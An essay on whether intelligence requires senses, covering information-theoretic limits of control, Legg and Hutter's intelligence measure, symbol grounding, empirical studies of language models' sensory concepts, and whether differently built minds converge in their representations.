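Suppose a reward is equally likely to be in any of eight boxes, and an agent may open only one. Without any observation, the agent succeeds one time in eight, whether it always opens the same box or picks one at random, and no matter how well it reasons.

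Now suppose the agent first gets a signal that can take *k* different values, where *k* is at most eight. A rule that assigns one box to each value can lead the agent to at most *k* different boxes. The agent can succeed only when the reward is in one of them, so its chance of success is at most *k* in 8. A light that shows red when the reward is in the left four boxes and green when it is in the right four raises the chance from one in eight to two in eight. A signal with eight values, or three yes-or-no answers, can make success certain. An agent that switches between rules at random can't do better than if it always used the best of them.

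A similar limit applies to any task that an agent either completes or fails. A signal with *k* possible values can make success at most *k* times as likely as it would be with the best blind action. For each value, the chance that the signal takes that value and the agent's response works is no greater than the chance that the same response would work if chosen blindly. That chance is at most the best blind action's chance of success, so adding up all *k* values gives the limit.

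An agent can also have information built in. If the reward is always in box three, an agent that evolution or an engineer has built to open box three never needs to look. But built-in information isn't enough when conditions change unpredictably. If someone moves the reward at random before every round, the agent needs a new signal every round. If the reward stays in the same place for many rounds, the agent can find it by trial and error, but it still has to observe whether each box it opens is empty.

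### The information bound

Entropy measures uncertainty about something's state. When all possible states are equally likely, it is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the right one, so the position of the reward has an entropy of three bits. Entropy is lower when some states are more likely than others. The general formula is *H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the probability of state *x*. Mutual information, written *I*(*X*;*C*), is the average amount by which learning *C* reduces uncertainty about *X*. The red or green light supplies one bit, because it leaves four possible boxes and so reduces the uncertainty from three bits to two.

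In 2000 Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, used these quantities to set a limit on what a controller can do. A controller acts on a system in an unknown state and moves it to a new one. To hold a system in a chosen state, it must leave little uncertainty about where the system ends up. Control takes more than this, since a system can also settle reliably in the wrong state, but it takes at least this. The bound is:

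Δ*H*(measuring) ≤ Δ*H*(blind) + *I*(*X*;*C*)

The left side is the uncertainty that a controller removes when it measures the system before acting. The terms on the right are the most uncertainty that any controller could remove without measuring the system, and the information that the measurement supplies.

Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example works like a lamp with one button that switches it between on and off. Someone in another room who doesn't know whether the lamp is on can press the button or not, but will be just as uncertain afterwards. Someone who knows can press it only when the lamp is on, to make sure it ends up off. Knowing this is one bit of information, and it removes one bit of uncertainty. A sensor that is wrong one time in ten gives the person about 0.53 bits of information, which removes about the same amount of uncertainty.

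A separate "off" button would make the sensor unnecessary, because pressing the button works whether the lamp is on or off. But in a chaotic system, every available action may increase the uncertainty. If uncertainty about the system's position grows by a factor of 2^*λ* at each step, a controller needs at least *λ* bits of new information per step to stop that growth. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd simulated a controller that held a chaotic system near a target from step 50 to step 150. The instability returned as soon as they switched the controller off.

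The bound allows one bit of information to help a controller remove over one bit more entropy than a blind controller would in the same situation. Suppose a counter is equally likely to be on any of four squares, A, B, C or D, so its position has two bits of entropy. One move takes it from A or B to A and leaves it alone on C or D. Another takes it from C or D to A, from A to C and from B to D. A blind controller allowed one move can reduce the entropy only to 1.5 bits. A controller that first learns whether the counter is in the pair A and B or the pair C and D can always bring it to A in one move, which removes both bits. That one bit of information lets it remove 1.5 bits more than the blind controller.

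The bound still holds, because in their later paper Touchette and Lloyd define the best blind controller over every possible starting uncertainty, not only the actual one. A blind controller that started with the counter on A or B could remove a full bit, and the measurement adds one more. The definition also explains why the bound is true. After its measurement, a controller learns nothing more before it acts, so it is in the position of a blind controller with less uncertainty left to remove.

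On the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, johnswentworth makes a similar point with a password. Suppose a ten-bit password unlocks a panel of 1,000 switches in random positions. Someone who learns the password can set every switch, so ten bits of information remove 1,000 bits of uncertainty about the switches. But learning the password raises the chance of success only from 1 in 1,024 to certainty, which is exactly the limit in the argument about boxes. How much a little information can achieve therefore depends on how we measure achievement and on what is available to someone who has the information.

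All these limits concern only the amount of information. The signal about the boxes could be a coloured light, a smell, a printed digit or a voltage. A text-only model that reads "box six" gets the same three bits as an animal that sees the reward go in. A sensor that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the controller can reverse its answers. The bound therefore supports the input claim for agents that act in an uncertain world, but it does not support the sensory claim or the cortex claim.

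### Measuring intelligence by reward

Legg and Hutter's formal measure of intelligence, in *Universal Intelligence*, also depends on action. They define the intelligence of an agent as:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every *μ* in *E*

- *π* is the agent, which they treat as a rule that gives the probability of each next action after everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, a similar rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
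- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's overall score.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a ten-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a twenty-bit description. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents that follow Occam's razor by preferring simple explanations. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Nobody can calculate the exact scores, since no program can compute *K* in every case.

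An agent without input has to follow a plan fixed in advance, and no plan suits every environment. Suppose an agent chooses "up" or "down" each turn in one of two environments. The first gives a reward of 1/2 for choosing "up" on the first turn, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on. The second gives the same rewards for "down". Whatever plan an agent without input follows, its total rewards in the two environments add up to 1, so it averages 1/2. An agent that observes its rewards can try "up" once and switch if it gets nothing. Its rewards total 1 in the first environment and 1/2 in the second, an average of 3/4.

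Some environments don't require any input. Legg and Hutter describe one that rewards an agent whenever its action differs from its previous one, so an agent that alternates between two actions gets the maximum reward. But their formula requires an action every turn, so an agent that proves theorems and never acts has to be treated as repeating the same action. It gets no reward even in this environment, and however many theorems it proves, it scores the same as a machine that does nothing.

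This could be a fault in the measure. A completely paralysed person would also score very low, but few people would say that paralysis in itself makes someone less intelligent. Similarly, cutting the output cable of a high-scoring machine would make its score collapse without changing its reasoning.

Legg and Hutter can reply that the machine with the cut cable can't achieve anything. They accept that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without pursuing any goal, but they set this possibility aside because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would have no practical consequences. They think an agent must be more than an "insightful spectator" to succeed in the real world.

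It seems better to distinguish two notions of intelligence. One is an ability that a mind can keep even when it can't use it, and the other is success in reaching goals. Someone might try to combine them by asking how well a silent thinker *would* do if it were connected to the world. This question has a fairly clear answer for a person who became paralysed as an adult, but a less clear one for a pure thinker, which may never have learned to interpret a signal or control anything. The answer could then depend on how someone connected the thinker and how much time it had to learn. The low score therefore shows that a pure thinker lacks the second kind of intelligence, but not that it lacks the first.

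The weights are open to dispute too. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify them. Legg and Hutter concede that the ranking of agents can change with the reference machine, the idealised computer on which they measure the length of programs. In principle, someone could choose a machine on which the shortest programs describe environments that reward inaction, and the silent thinker would then score well. Legg and Hutter expect the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they have no fully satisfactory way to choose one.

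The formula doesn't favour any kind of sensor. Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans would score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the human brain specialises in signals from human sense organs.

### Does a general mind need sensory modalities?

A defender of the sensory claim can accept all this and argue that a mind must process its input in a particular way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), "An AI needs sensory modalities". He used "modality" to mean a system that detects features in layers, building complex ones from simple ones, as the visual system builds shapes from edges.

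In Yudkowsky's account, a mind abstracts concepts from patterns in its modalities. It uses those concepts to recognise new things and, by running the feature detectors in reverse, to construct mental imagery. Thoughts are combinations of concepts, so a mind without modalities would have no concepts to form thoughts from. This account resembles strong concept empiricism.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that early AI researchers had tried to do without modalities and failed. But he admitted that this argument is far too general, since their failure could equally be blamed on leaving out other human features, such as walking on two legs. His case therefore depends on his account of concepts.

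He didn't think an AI should copy the human senses. He suggested that human thought may rely on sensory systems partly because those systems already existed when higher abilities began to evolve. For an early AI, he proposed a modality for simulated billiard balls, a 100-by-100 Go board or program code.

In *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) used the term "codic cortex" for a modality that would see code rather than write it. Human programmers read a program line by line to work out what it does, but they lose track of the details if it is long. An AI with a codic cortex would take in all the code at once, within the limits of its working memory. It might notice a missing safety check as directly as people notice an edge. He suggested that one way to build this ability would be to run each line on a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones, to form a picture of what the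 line does.

His 2002 paper gives a more specific test. Each number in the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, and so on) after the first two is the sum of the two before it. One program finds a number by calling itself to find the two earlier ones, while another starts with the first two numbers and works forward by addition. A codic cortex should perceive these as the same piece of code, just as people see a tilted chess pawn as the same pawn.

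Yudkowsky based this test on colour vision. The way natural surfaces reflect light varies along about five to seven dimensions, so the three types of cone in the human eye can't tell all surfaces apart. But natural lighting varies along only three dimensions, so three types are just enough to keep an object's colour looking the same as the light changes. He concluded that a modality's job is to pick out what stays the same.

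Code may be less suited to this than coloured surfaces. People can ignore most of the detail in a wall, but a single wrong character can break a program, and no general method can decide whether two given programs always give the same results. Yudkowsky partly anticipated this problem. Human vision works only on the kinds of scene people encounter, and he thought a codic modality that worked equally well on every possible program would probably be extracting the wrong information. A codic modality could instead recognise ordinary code at a glance and leave exact checking to slower reasoning.

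Current language models write working programs without a hand-built codic cortex. Their training text includes a lot of code, and the same network processes code and ordinary language. Engineers choose how to split the text into short pieces, but this step doesn't detect what a program does. These models refute Yudkowsky if he meant that engineers must design a modality for code before an AI can program, but he presented designing modalities as a practical route for an early AI. A mind could also need a modality that nobody has to build by hand.

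Training gives a network its own features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to something in the input. By Yudkowsky's standards, these features would count as a codic cortex if they formed layers, picked out what different versions of an algorithm have in common, and helped the model form concepts about code. The model's skill at programming would not be enough. Yudkowsky denied that a compiler, which translates code into instructions a machine can run, has a codic cortex. He also denied that Deep Blue had a sensory modality for chess, because it didn't notice features that recurred across the positions it searched. A spreadsheet doesn't qualify as a "budgetary cortex" either, because it isn't part of a larger system that forms concepts.

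An experimenter could test this by giving a model many pairs of programs like the two for Fibonacci, without any names that reveal their purpose. Each pair would come with a lookalike that differs from one of the programs by a single character that changes what it does. If the model has something like a codic cortex, some of its internal activity should be more similar for the two matching programs than for a program and its lookalike. The experimenter would then need to alter that activity and check whether the model's answers about the code changed, since a network may contain information it doesn't use.

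A positive result would support a much weaker form of Yudkowsky's claim. The modality would have come from training on text, and it wouldn't have to involve felt experience or anything like a picture. Counting every useful learned feature as a modality would make the claim true of all successful networks by definition. Yudkowsky warned, in his discussion of the spreadsheet, that using the term "sensory modality" so loosely would make it meaningless.

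## What language models trained on text show

Many researchers think that a program trained only on text can't think or understand language, because nothing connects its words to the things they stand for. Chalmers sets out their reasoning as an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. Therefore language models lack genuine thought.

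The conclusion follows if the premises are true. But the best-known writers behind the argument were mostly concerned with the meaning of words, and extending it to thought in general requires a further step.

### Learning a language from a dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols in a computer could mean something to the computer, and not only to the people who interpret them. The programs he had in mind combine symbols by rules based only on the symbols' shapes, not on what they stand for. He compared this to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which Chinese words are defined only by other Chinese words.

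*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) uses graph theory, the mathematics of networks, to show where someone learning words only from definitions gets stuck. Some definitions are circular. If a dictionary defines "big" as "large" and "large" as "big", a reader who knows neither word can't learn either. But a reader who already knows the right subset of words can learn all the others from their definitions, so only some words need a connection to something outside the dictionary.

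The paper adds that this outside information must be nonverbal, but not necessarily sensory. A pure thinker that understood arithmetic might learn number words without sensing anything, by noticing that certain symbols behave like "two", "plus" and "four", but it couldn't learn "horse" this way.

Harnad thought the problem could be solved by a system in which the names of categories get their meaning from sensory representations and other symbols build on those names. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), he criticized only symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules, and he wanted to combine symbolic AI with neural networks. Language models are neural networks, so his argument doesn't automatically apply to them. But he wanted the networks to link names to sensory input, and a network trained only on text has no sensory input.

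### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. They argue that a language model trained only to predict text can't learn this relation, because its training data contains the expressions but not the intentions.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't visit or see the islands, but it learns to predict one speaker's replies, then cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It handles small talk well. When the other speaker describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus can plausibly reply "Cool idea, great job!", because her friend answered similar messages that way. Then a bear attacks her,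 and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never learned what "bear" or "stick" refers to.

Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models usually give sensible advice, which counts against the prediction that a system trained on text will break down as soon as someone needs practical help. However, the octopus had overheard only two people, whereas models train on text that includes plenty of advice about bears. Bender and Koller's argument also covers only systems trained purely to predict text, and developers usually train their models further on human feedback.

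They make the same argument about a model trained only on Java programs, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs. They take a program's meaning to be the way it turns inputs into outputs, which this model would never see. In actual training text, however, programmers often post a program together with its output. Since the output is also text, a model can learn from both. For the word "bear", the model gets only more words about bears, so the argument is stronger for words that refer to physical things than for code.

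The octopus isn't a good example of a creature that can't think, though, because it has senses and Bender and Koller describe it as extremely intelligent. It lacks a link between English words and the things on the islands. A person with only a Chinese dictionary lacks the same kind of link for Chinese words, and can obviously think. Both examples therefore support the claim that learning a language requires some link between its words and the world, but not the premise that thought requires senses.

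The philosopher Jacob Browning and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue in *AI and the limits of language* (2022) that a system trained on words alone will never reach a human level of understanding, though they allow it some. Chalmers also quotes the psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy (2023), who hold that word meaning "must be grounded in perception and action", in AI systems as well as in people. In a March 2023 debate organised by the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, LeCun, Lake and Browning defended the need for grounding, while Chalmers, the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and the psychologist Gary Lupyan argued against it.

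### Thinkers that can talk

Text input counts as a sense under Chalmers's broad definition, so someone can deny that language models lack senses. But this reply achieves little, because a critic can restate the argument in terms of senses other than language, which a text-only model clearly lacks.

The argument therefore depends on the premise that thought requires senses. That premise is false if pure thinkers are possible, whether or not text counts as a sense. But a pure thinker has no contact with anything, so Chalmers introduces the "pure thinker/talker" as a closer parallel to a language model. It is a pure thinker that can also understand and reply to messages without seeing or hearing them.

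A thinker/talker could think about many things that a pure thinker can't. If it reads that Obama comes from Hawaii and was US president from 2009, it can start to think about Obama, just as people can think about someone they have only read about, because the name reaches it through a chain of speakers that began with people who had met him. Chalmers applies Putnam's Twin Earth example to thinker/talkers. Two physically identical thinker/talkers, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, would refer to different liquids by "water" because their linguistic communities do. But a thinker/talker, like a pure thinker, would have only Mary's partial grasp of red.

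The example leaves out how a thinker/talker would learn its language. People who learn a name from a newspaper already understand nearly all the other words in the article. Chalmers stipulates that his thinker/talker understands language. If he is right, understanding is possible without any other senses. Bender and Koller deny that training on text alone could produce understanding, and they might also be right. Chalmers doesn't claim that language models are thinker/talkers, only that their lack of senses doesn't rule it out.

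Chalmers, in his slides for the 2023 debate *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, distinguishes behaving as if one understands from experiencing understanding. He thought the models of the time might do the former but not the latter. In his view, whether they "really" understand is partly a question of how to use the word. Experiments can't answer that question, but they can measure how closely a model's use of concepts matches a person's, and whether the match is worse for concepts that depend most on the senses.

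### Rating flowers without smelling them

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,442 English words with those of four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. People had rated, for example, how exciting the word "flower" is, how much they experience flowers by smelling, and how much they experience them through actions of the torso.

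The models got nearly the same instructions as the people. Their first answers were that they had no body and couldn't experience anything, so the researchers asked how much *human beings* experience each thing. The experiment therefore tests a model's answers about human experience, and even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model has any experience of its own.

People don't fully agree with one another, so for each feature the researchers checked whether a model's ratings were significantly less similar to an individual person's than two people's ratings were to each other.

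| Kind of feature | Examples | Comparisons in which the model was not significantly less similar |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory | Excitement, pleasantness, size | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | Smell, touch, sight | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | Actions of the hand, mouth, torso | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 had all six of the successes on sensory and motor features. In a comparison of how each model arranged the words relative to one another, OpenAI's models were only slightly less human-like for sensory features than for non-sensory ones, but much less human-like for motor features. Google's models did about equally badly on sensory and motor features. So the steady decline from non-sensory to sensory to motor features is clearer in the overall counts than in some of the individual models.

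Xu, Peng and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may rarely describe in writing how they use their bodies, or movement concepts may depend more on having a body. More text could solve the problem only if the first explanation is right.

A later experiment gives some support to the idea that missing information is part of the problem. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of words and tested it on other words. The training gave the model numbers supplied by people with senses, but no new sense of its own. The similarity between its arrangement of the tested words and the human arrangement rose from 0.19 to 0.72. A version trained only on Dutch ratings of sensory features also improved on English words for motor features,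 from 0.11 to 0.35.

But the training may also have taught the model how to use a rating scale. When Wu and colleagues trained it on questions and answers about sensory features instead of on ratings, its ratings improved much less. A low score can therefore mean that a model lacks the information or that it doesn't use it as the task requires.

### Did images make the difference?

To estimate the effect of training on images, Xu, Peng and colleagues compared GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images and text, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained only on text. They used the human ratings to measure how closely each of the 18 features is linked to vision. For example, how easily people can imagine something is strongly linked to vision, but taste is not. If images helped, GPT-4 should have improved on GPT-3.5 most in the features linked to vision.

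GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 more for features with a stronger link to vision. The strength of that link accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement, compared with only 26 per cent when Gemini was compared with PaLM. The correlation between the model's and people's ratings of how concrete words are rose from 0.71 for GPT-3.5 to 0.93 for GPT-4, while the correlation for ratings of how exciting words are stayed at 0.64. If GPT-4 were simply better at everything, it should have improved more evenly.

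Still, GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in more than its training on images. The companies disclose little about how they train their models, so outsiders can't control for the amount of text, the size of the network or the later training. A more capable model might also learn more from text alone about how things look, because people often write about appearance. Comparing a weaker and a stronger text-only model would test this. If the stronger one improved in the same pattern, images would not be needed to explain the improvement.

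Xu, Peng and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model that handles only text, performed about as well overall as GPT-4. They cite this as further evidence that language models struggle with sensory features, but it also means that GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 may not have required images. GPT-4o-mini, which Wu and colleagues tested, accepts images, yet before the extra training its ratings agreed least with people's on vision, with a correlation of −0.08. Images may have helped GPT-4, but the evidence for this is much weaker than it seems from the 70 per cent figure.

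### Concepts learned by predicting text

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They mainly studied LLaMA3-70B, an open model trained only to predict text. They gave it descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had it produce the word described. After 24 examples, it gave the exact word about 89 per cent of the time.

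The researchers then examined the model's internal activity after it had read a description but before it produced the word. Similar concepts produced similar activity, which let the researchers sort objects into human categories such as animals and food with 91 per cent accuracy. They also used the activity to place things on 52 scales, such as animals by speed, and the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82.

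The match was weaker where appearance mattered. People had looked at sets of three pictures and picked the odd one out. Predictions from the model's activity agreed with their choices 52 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. The highest possible score was about 68 per cent, because people disagreed with one another. The model did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture. Xu, Zhang and colleagues compare this to people born blind, who also differ most from sighted people on colour.

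The two teams' results are therefore compatible. One team asked mainly how much people experience things through particular senses and body parts, and the other mainly which objects are alike and how they rank by size or speed. Text contains much more about the speed of cheetahs than about which torso movements people associate with a flower. Both teams found larger gaps in perceptual features.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues connect their findings to the theory that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Newman's objection applies to this theory, because a model could have the right pattern of relations among colours without anything linking "red" to red things. Chalmers's linguistic community could supply that link, since the people who wrote the text used "red" for red things. The model's word may therefore refer to the same colour, much as a blind person's does.

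### Rating words and listing what comes to mind

A model may also contain information that doesn't affect what it writes. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models two kinds of task that psychologists had given to people. In one, the models listed properties or situations they associated with abstract nouns such as "justice". In the other, they rated nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly a word relates to emotion, sound or time.

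The researchers sorted the listed properties into categories, including sensation and movement, inner states and emotions, social matters, and word associations. They checked whether models and people used each category for the same words. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Models listed more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. In a second experiment with different words and categories, the best correlation between a model and people was 0.33, compared with 0.91 between groups of people.

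On the rating task, the best model reached 0.76, not far below the human ceiling of about 0.89. Larger models did better at rating but not reliably better at listing.

The 0.97 figure is a demanding standard because it compares the averages of two groups. A single person would match a group average much less closely, and ten runs of one model may be more like one person answering ten times than like ten people. But this can't be the whole explanation, because models from different companies resembled one another more than they resembled people. They share a way of answering that isn't just random variation.

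A lack of images doesn't explain the gap either, since the models included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, which all accept images. The models may have learned to answer questions about a word in the style of a reference book. If so, the results reflect how developers train models to write as much as they reflect the models' concepts. Researchers could test this more fairly by asking for the same properties in several ways, such as in a story or a diary entry, and checking whether the emotions appear.

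The gap between rating and listing resembles Connolly's finding that most blind people could name the colours of fruit but didn't sort fruit by colour. In both cases, the information was available but had less influence when nobody asked about it directly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that a model may not use its human-like concepts when it generates ordinary text.

These experiments measure how closely models resemble people, and don't directly test whether a model thinks. A Martian could think well with concepts that would score badly. The results fit Chalmers's expectation that a system without senses would have its clearest limits in sensory and bodily concepts. They fit less well with the strongest form of the grounding view, on which text alone should give a model no concepts at all. A defender of that view can reply that the models only reproduce patterns in what people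 write about their concepts, and ratings closer to people's won't settle that dispute.

### Do images improve performance on text?

How closely a model resembles people is also a separate question from how well it performs. Chalmers was surprised that the text-only and image-trained versions of GPT-4 had such similar exam results, and in his 2023 slides he described the benefit of images as sometimes small and sometimes absent. Those comparisons are now old, and the newer results, from 2025 and 2026, concern word ratings and associations, which are only indirect evidence about exams or reasoning problems. The newer results suggest that images help most with questions about colour, texture and shape, and little with questions about subjects such as contract law.

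Chalmers argues that any benefit of training on images comes from the information they contain, not their format. A picture contains details that no caption mentions, so a model trained on pictures may know more. But he expects that if an equally large text-only model received all the image data written out as text, the two models would do about equally well on text tasks, provided both were powerful enough. Researchers could test this by training three models of the same design on the same text, the first with nothing added, the second with images, and the third with the same images written out as text. If the second beat the first but not the third, the benefit would come from the extra information.

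Earlier colour studies, from 2021 and 2022, fit this view. Pavlick and other researchers found that models trained on text about colours arranged them in nearly the same way as models that also processed images. Such an arrangement might put orange between red and yellow, and a model can use it to answer many questions about colour without having seen any. Chalmers makes the same point about Mary. If she could reason perfectly, seeing red for the first time would give her a new experience but might not help her answer any more questions.

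It is unclear what counts as a sense-like representation. A computer stores both a picture and a written-out version of it as strings of numbers, and a language model processes the two in similar ways, so it would be odd if only the picture gave the model something like sight. Perhaps neither does, or perhaps text and images play different roles within the model. Chalmers leans slightly towards thinking that a text-only model also has a kind of sensing if it handles written-out pictures well enough.

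His answer would make text-only models a less clear counterexample to the claim that intelligence needs sense-like experience or representation. Even the arrangement of colours that a model learns from ordinary text is a little like an analog representation, because the more alike two colours are, the closer together they are in it. A defender of the sensory claim could say that such a model has sense-like representations but acquired them in an unusual way. But then the claim would no longer imply that intelligence requires seeing, hearing or touching anything.

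### Text from people with senses

People with senses wrote most of the text that language models learn from. When a model ranks a cheetah as faster than a cow, it relies on what people saw and wrote down. Language models therefore can't show that knowledge of the world could exist if nobody had ever sensed anything.

The sense-thought thesis says that each thinker must have been able to sense. If a text-only model thinks, and if text doesn't count as a sense, the model refutes the thesis even though it learned everything from people who could see. The source of the text matters more for a different claim, that knowledge of the world has to begin with somebody's senses. Language models don't count against that claim, because the people they learned from had senses.

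Learning from other people's descriptions is also inefficient. Xu, Peng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 trained on as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years. A child learns what a flower is from far fewer words, with the help of eyes, hands and a nose. So even if senses aren't necessary, they may make concepts much easier to learn.

The most capable models are also becoming harder to use as a test. They now take images, and their developers seldom reveal exactly what the models were trained on, so outsiders cannot tell which abilities came from text. The clearest evidence comes from open models such as LLaMA3-70B, which researchers can inspect but are less capable than the leading ones. Even a new text-only model might be trained on descriptions that other models wrote after processing images.

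## Whether an unfamiliar mind is harder to understand or control

Crows and octopuses are intelligent without a neocortex, and if Chalmers is right, some possible minds have no senses either. There could therefore be minds that work very differently from human ones, and language models may already be among them. People who worry about such minds often reason in three steps:

1. A mind with an unfamiliar structure thinks in unfamiliar ways.
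2. Unfamiliar thinking is harder to understand.
3. Whatever is harder to understand is harder to control.

If all three steps hold without exception, a mind with an unfamiliar structure must be harder to control. But the steps are more plausible as tendencies, and a chain of tendencies can lead to a false conclusion. For example, penguins are birds and birds can usually fly, but penguins can't. Even if all three steps are usually true, the conclusion could be false of the minds people worry about.

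### The space of possible minds

In 1984 the philosopher Aaron Sloman invited other scholars to describe "the space of possible minds". The computer scientist Murray Shanahan took up the phrase in his 2016 essay *Conscious exotica*. He includes the minds of chimpanzees, crows and octopuses, any that evolved on other planets, and any that could have evolved on Earth but didn't. Sloman wrote, in a passage quoted by Big Think, that the space "is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy". He thought it had many divisions rather than a single boundary between things with minds and things without. According to Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014), Sloman hoped researchers would examine how systems resemble and differ from one another. His proposal for such a survey doesn't imply that people can't understand minds very different from their own.

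Yudkowsky's similar phrase "mind design space" usually comes with a warning against generalizing about minds. *Mind design space is wide*, a page on the AI safety reference site Arbital, describes all the humans who have ever lived as one tiny dot in this space, because they share the same cerebral cortex, cerebellum and thalamus. "Artificial intelligence" then refers to everything outside the dot. If a design involves a billion yes-or-no choices, there are at least 2^1,000,000,000 possible designs, and a claim about every possible mind has that many chances to be false.

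This is a good reason not to assume that all AI systems will be alike or resemble people. But we can't tell much about whether a claim is true from the number of cases it covers. "Every even number is divisible by two" covers infinitely many cases and is true. Touchette and Lloyd's limit on control applies to every controller, however it works, because it follows from what information is.

We also can't infer from the number of possible minds which ones people will build. Most ways of arranging metal produce nothing that flies, yet rival companies build similar airliners because engineers choose from the designs that work. A language model must also be something that training on human text can produce. Arbital acknowledges that most designs might share a property even if some don't. For the systems that exist now, comparing trained networks is more useful than counting possible ones.

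### Do different networks learn the same things?

A network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a long list of numbers called a representation. Two networks may use completely different numbers for the same input, so researchers compare which inputs each network represents similarly. For example, if one network gives a wolf and a husky similar numbers, researchers check whether the other does too.

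*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) compared 78 vision models that differed in design and training. For each picture, it listed the other pictures that each model represented most similarly, then measured how much the lists from different models overlapped. The lists overlapped more among models that did well across a range of tasks than among models that did badly.

Huh and colleagues then gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the pictures. They think this is because pictures and text both come from the same world. Fewer representations suit a network that must handle more tasks, so capable networks should end up with similar ones. They call the possible end point "platonic", after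 Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. They accept that networks with different inputs may never match completely, since touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

Some of the apparent agreement is due to chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that two common practices inflate the scores of large networks. Measures that compare whole arrangements, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), rise as the lists of numbers get longer relative to the number of inputs, even if the numbers are random. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks of 10 layers allow 100 comparisons and two of 50 layers allow 2,500, so chance alone will produce a better match between the deeper pair.

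To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the inputs so that the captions no longer belonged to the pictures, recalculated the score each time, and counted only the agreement beyond what shuffling could easily produce. They tested 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. The correction reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between ability and nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. That overlap is hard to inflate because, with ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, chance produces only about 1 per cent, however large the network is.

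More capable networks therefore become more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how close they place them. Two maps could likewise show the same towns as neighbours and still have quite different shapes. Huh and colleagues mainly measured nearest neighbours, so their main result still holds, but their claim that networks increasingly measure *distance* alike is less well supported. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also reports that more capable networks are more alike only by the nearest-neighbour measure, and that researchers disagree about what the networks are converging on.

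Similar arrangements might also stand for different things. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a network state responds to horses, but also to cows on a dark night. The state might represent horses and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent "horse or cow in the dark" and always be right. Finding a matching state in a second network doesn't show which of these it represents. Like Newman's objection, this is a reason to doubt that structure alone determines what a thought is about. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis would consider what networks use their representations for.

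Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models answering 800 questions. They divided each model's layers at the point where a simple test could first tell, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Across 91 pairs of models, the average score on CKA, a measure of how similar two models' internal representations are, was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. Usama and Chang conclude that the models take in questions similarly but reason about them differently.

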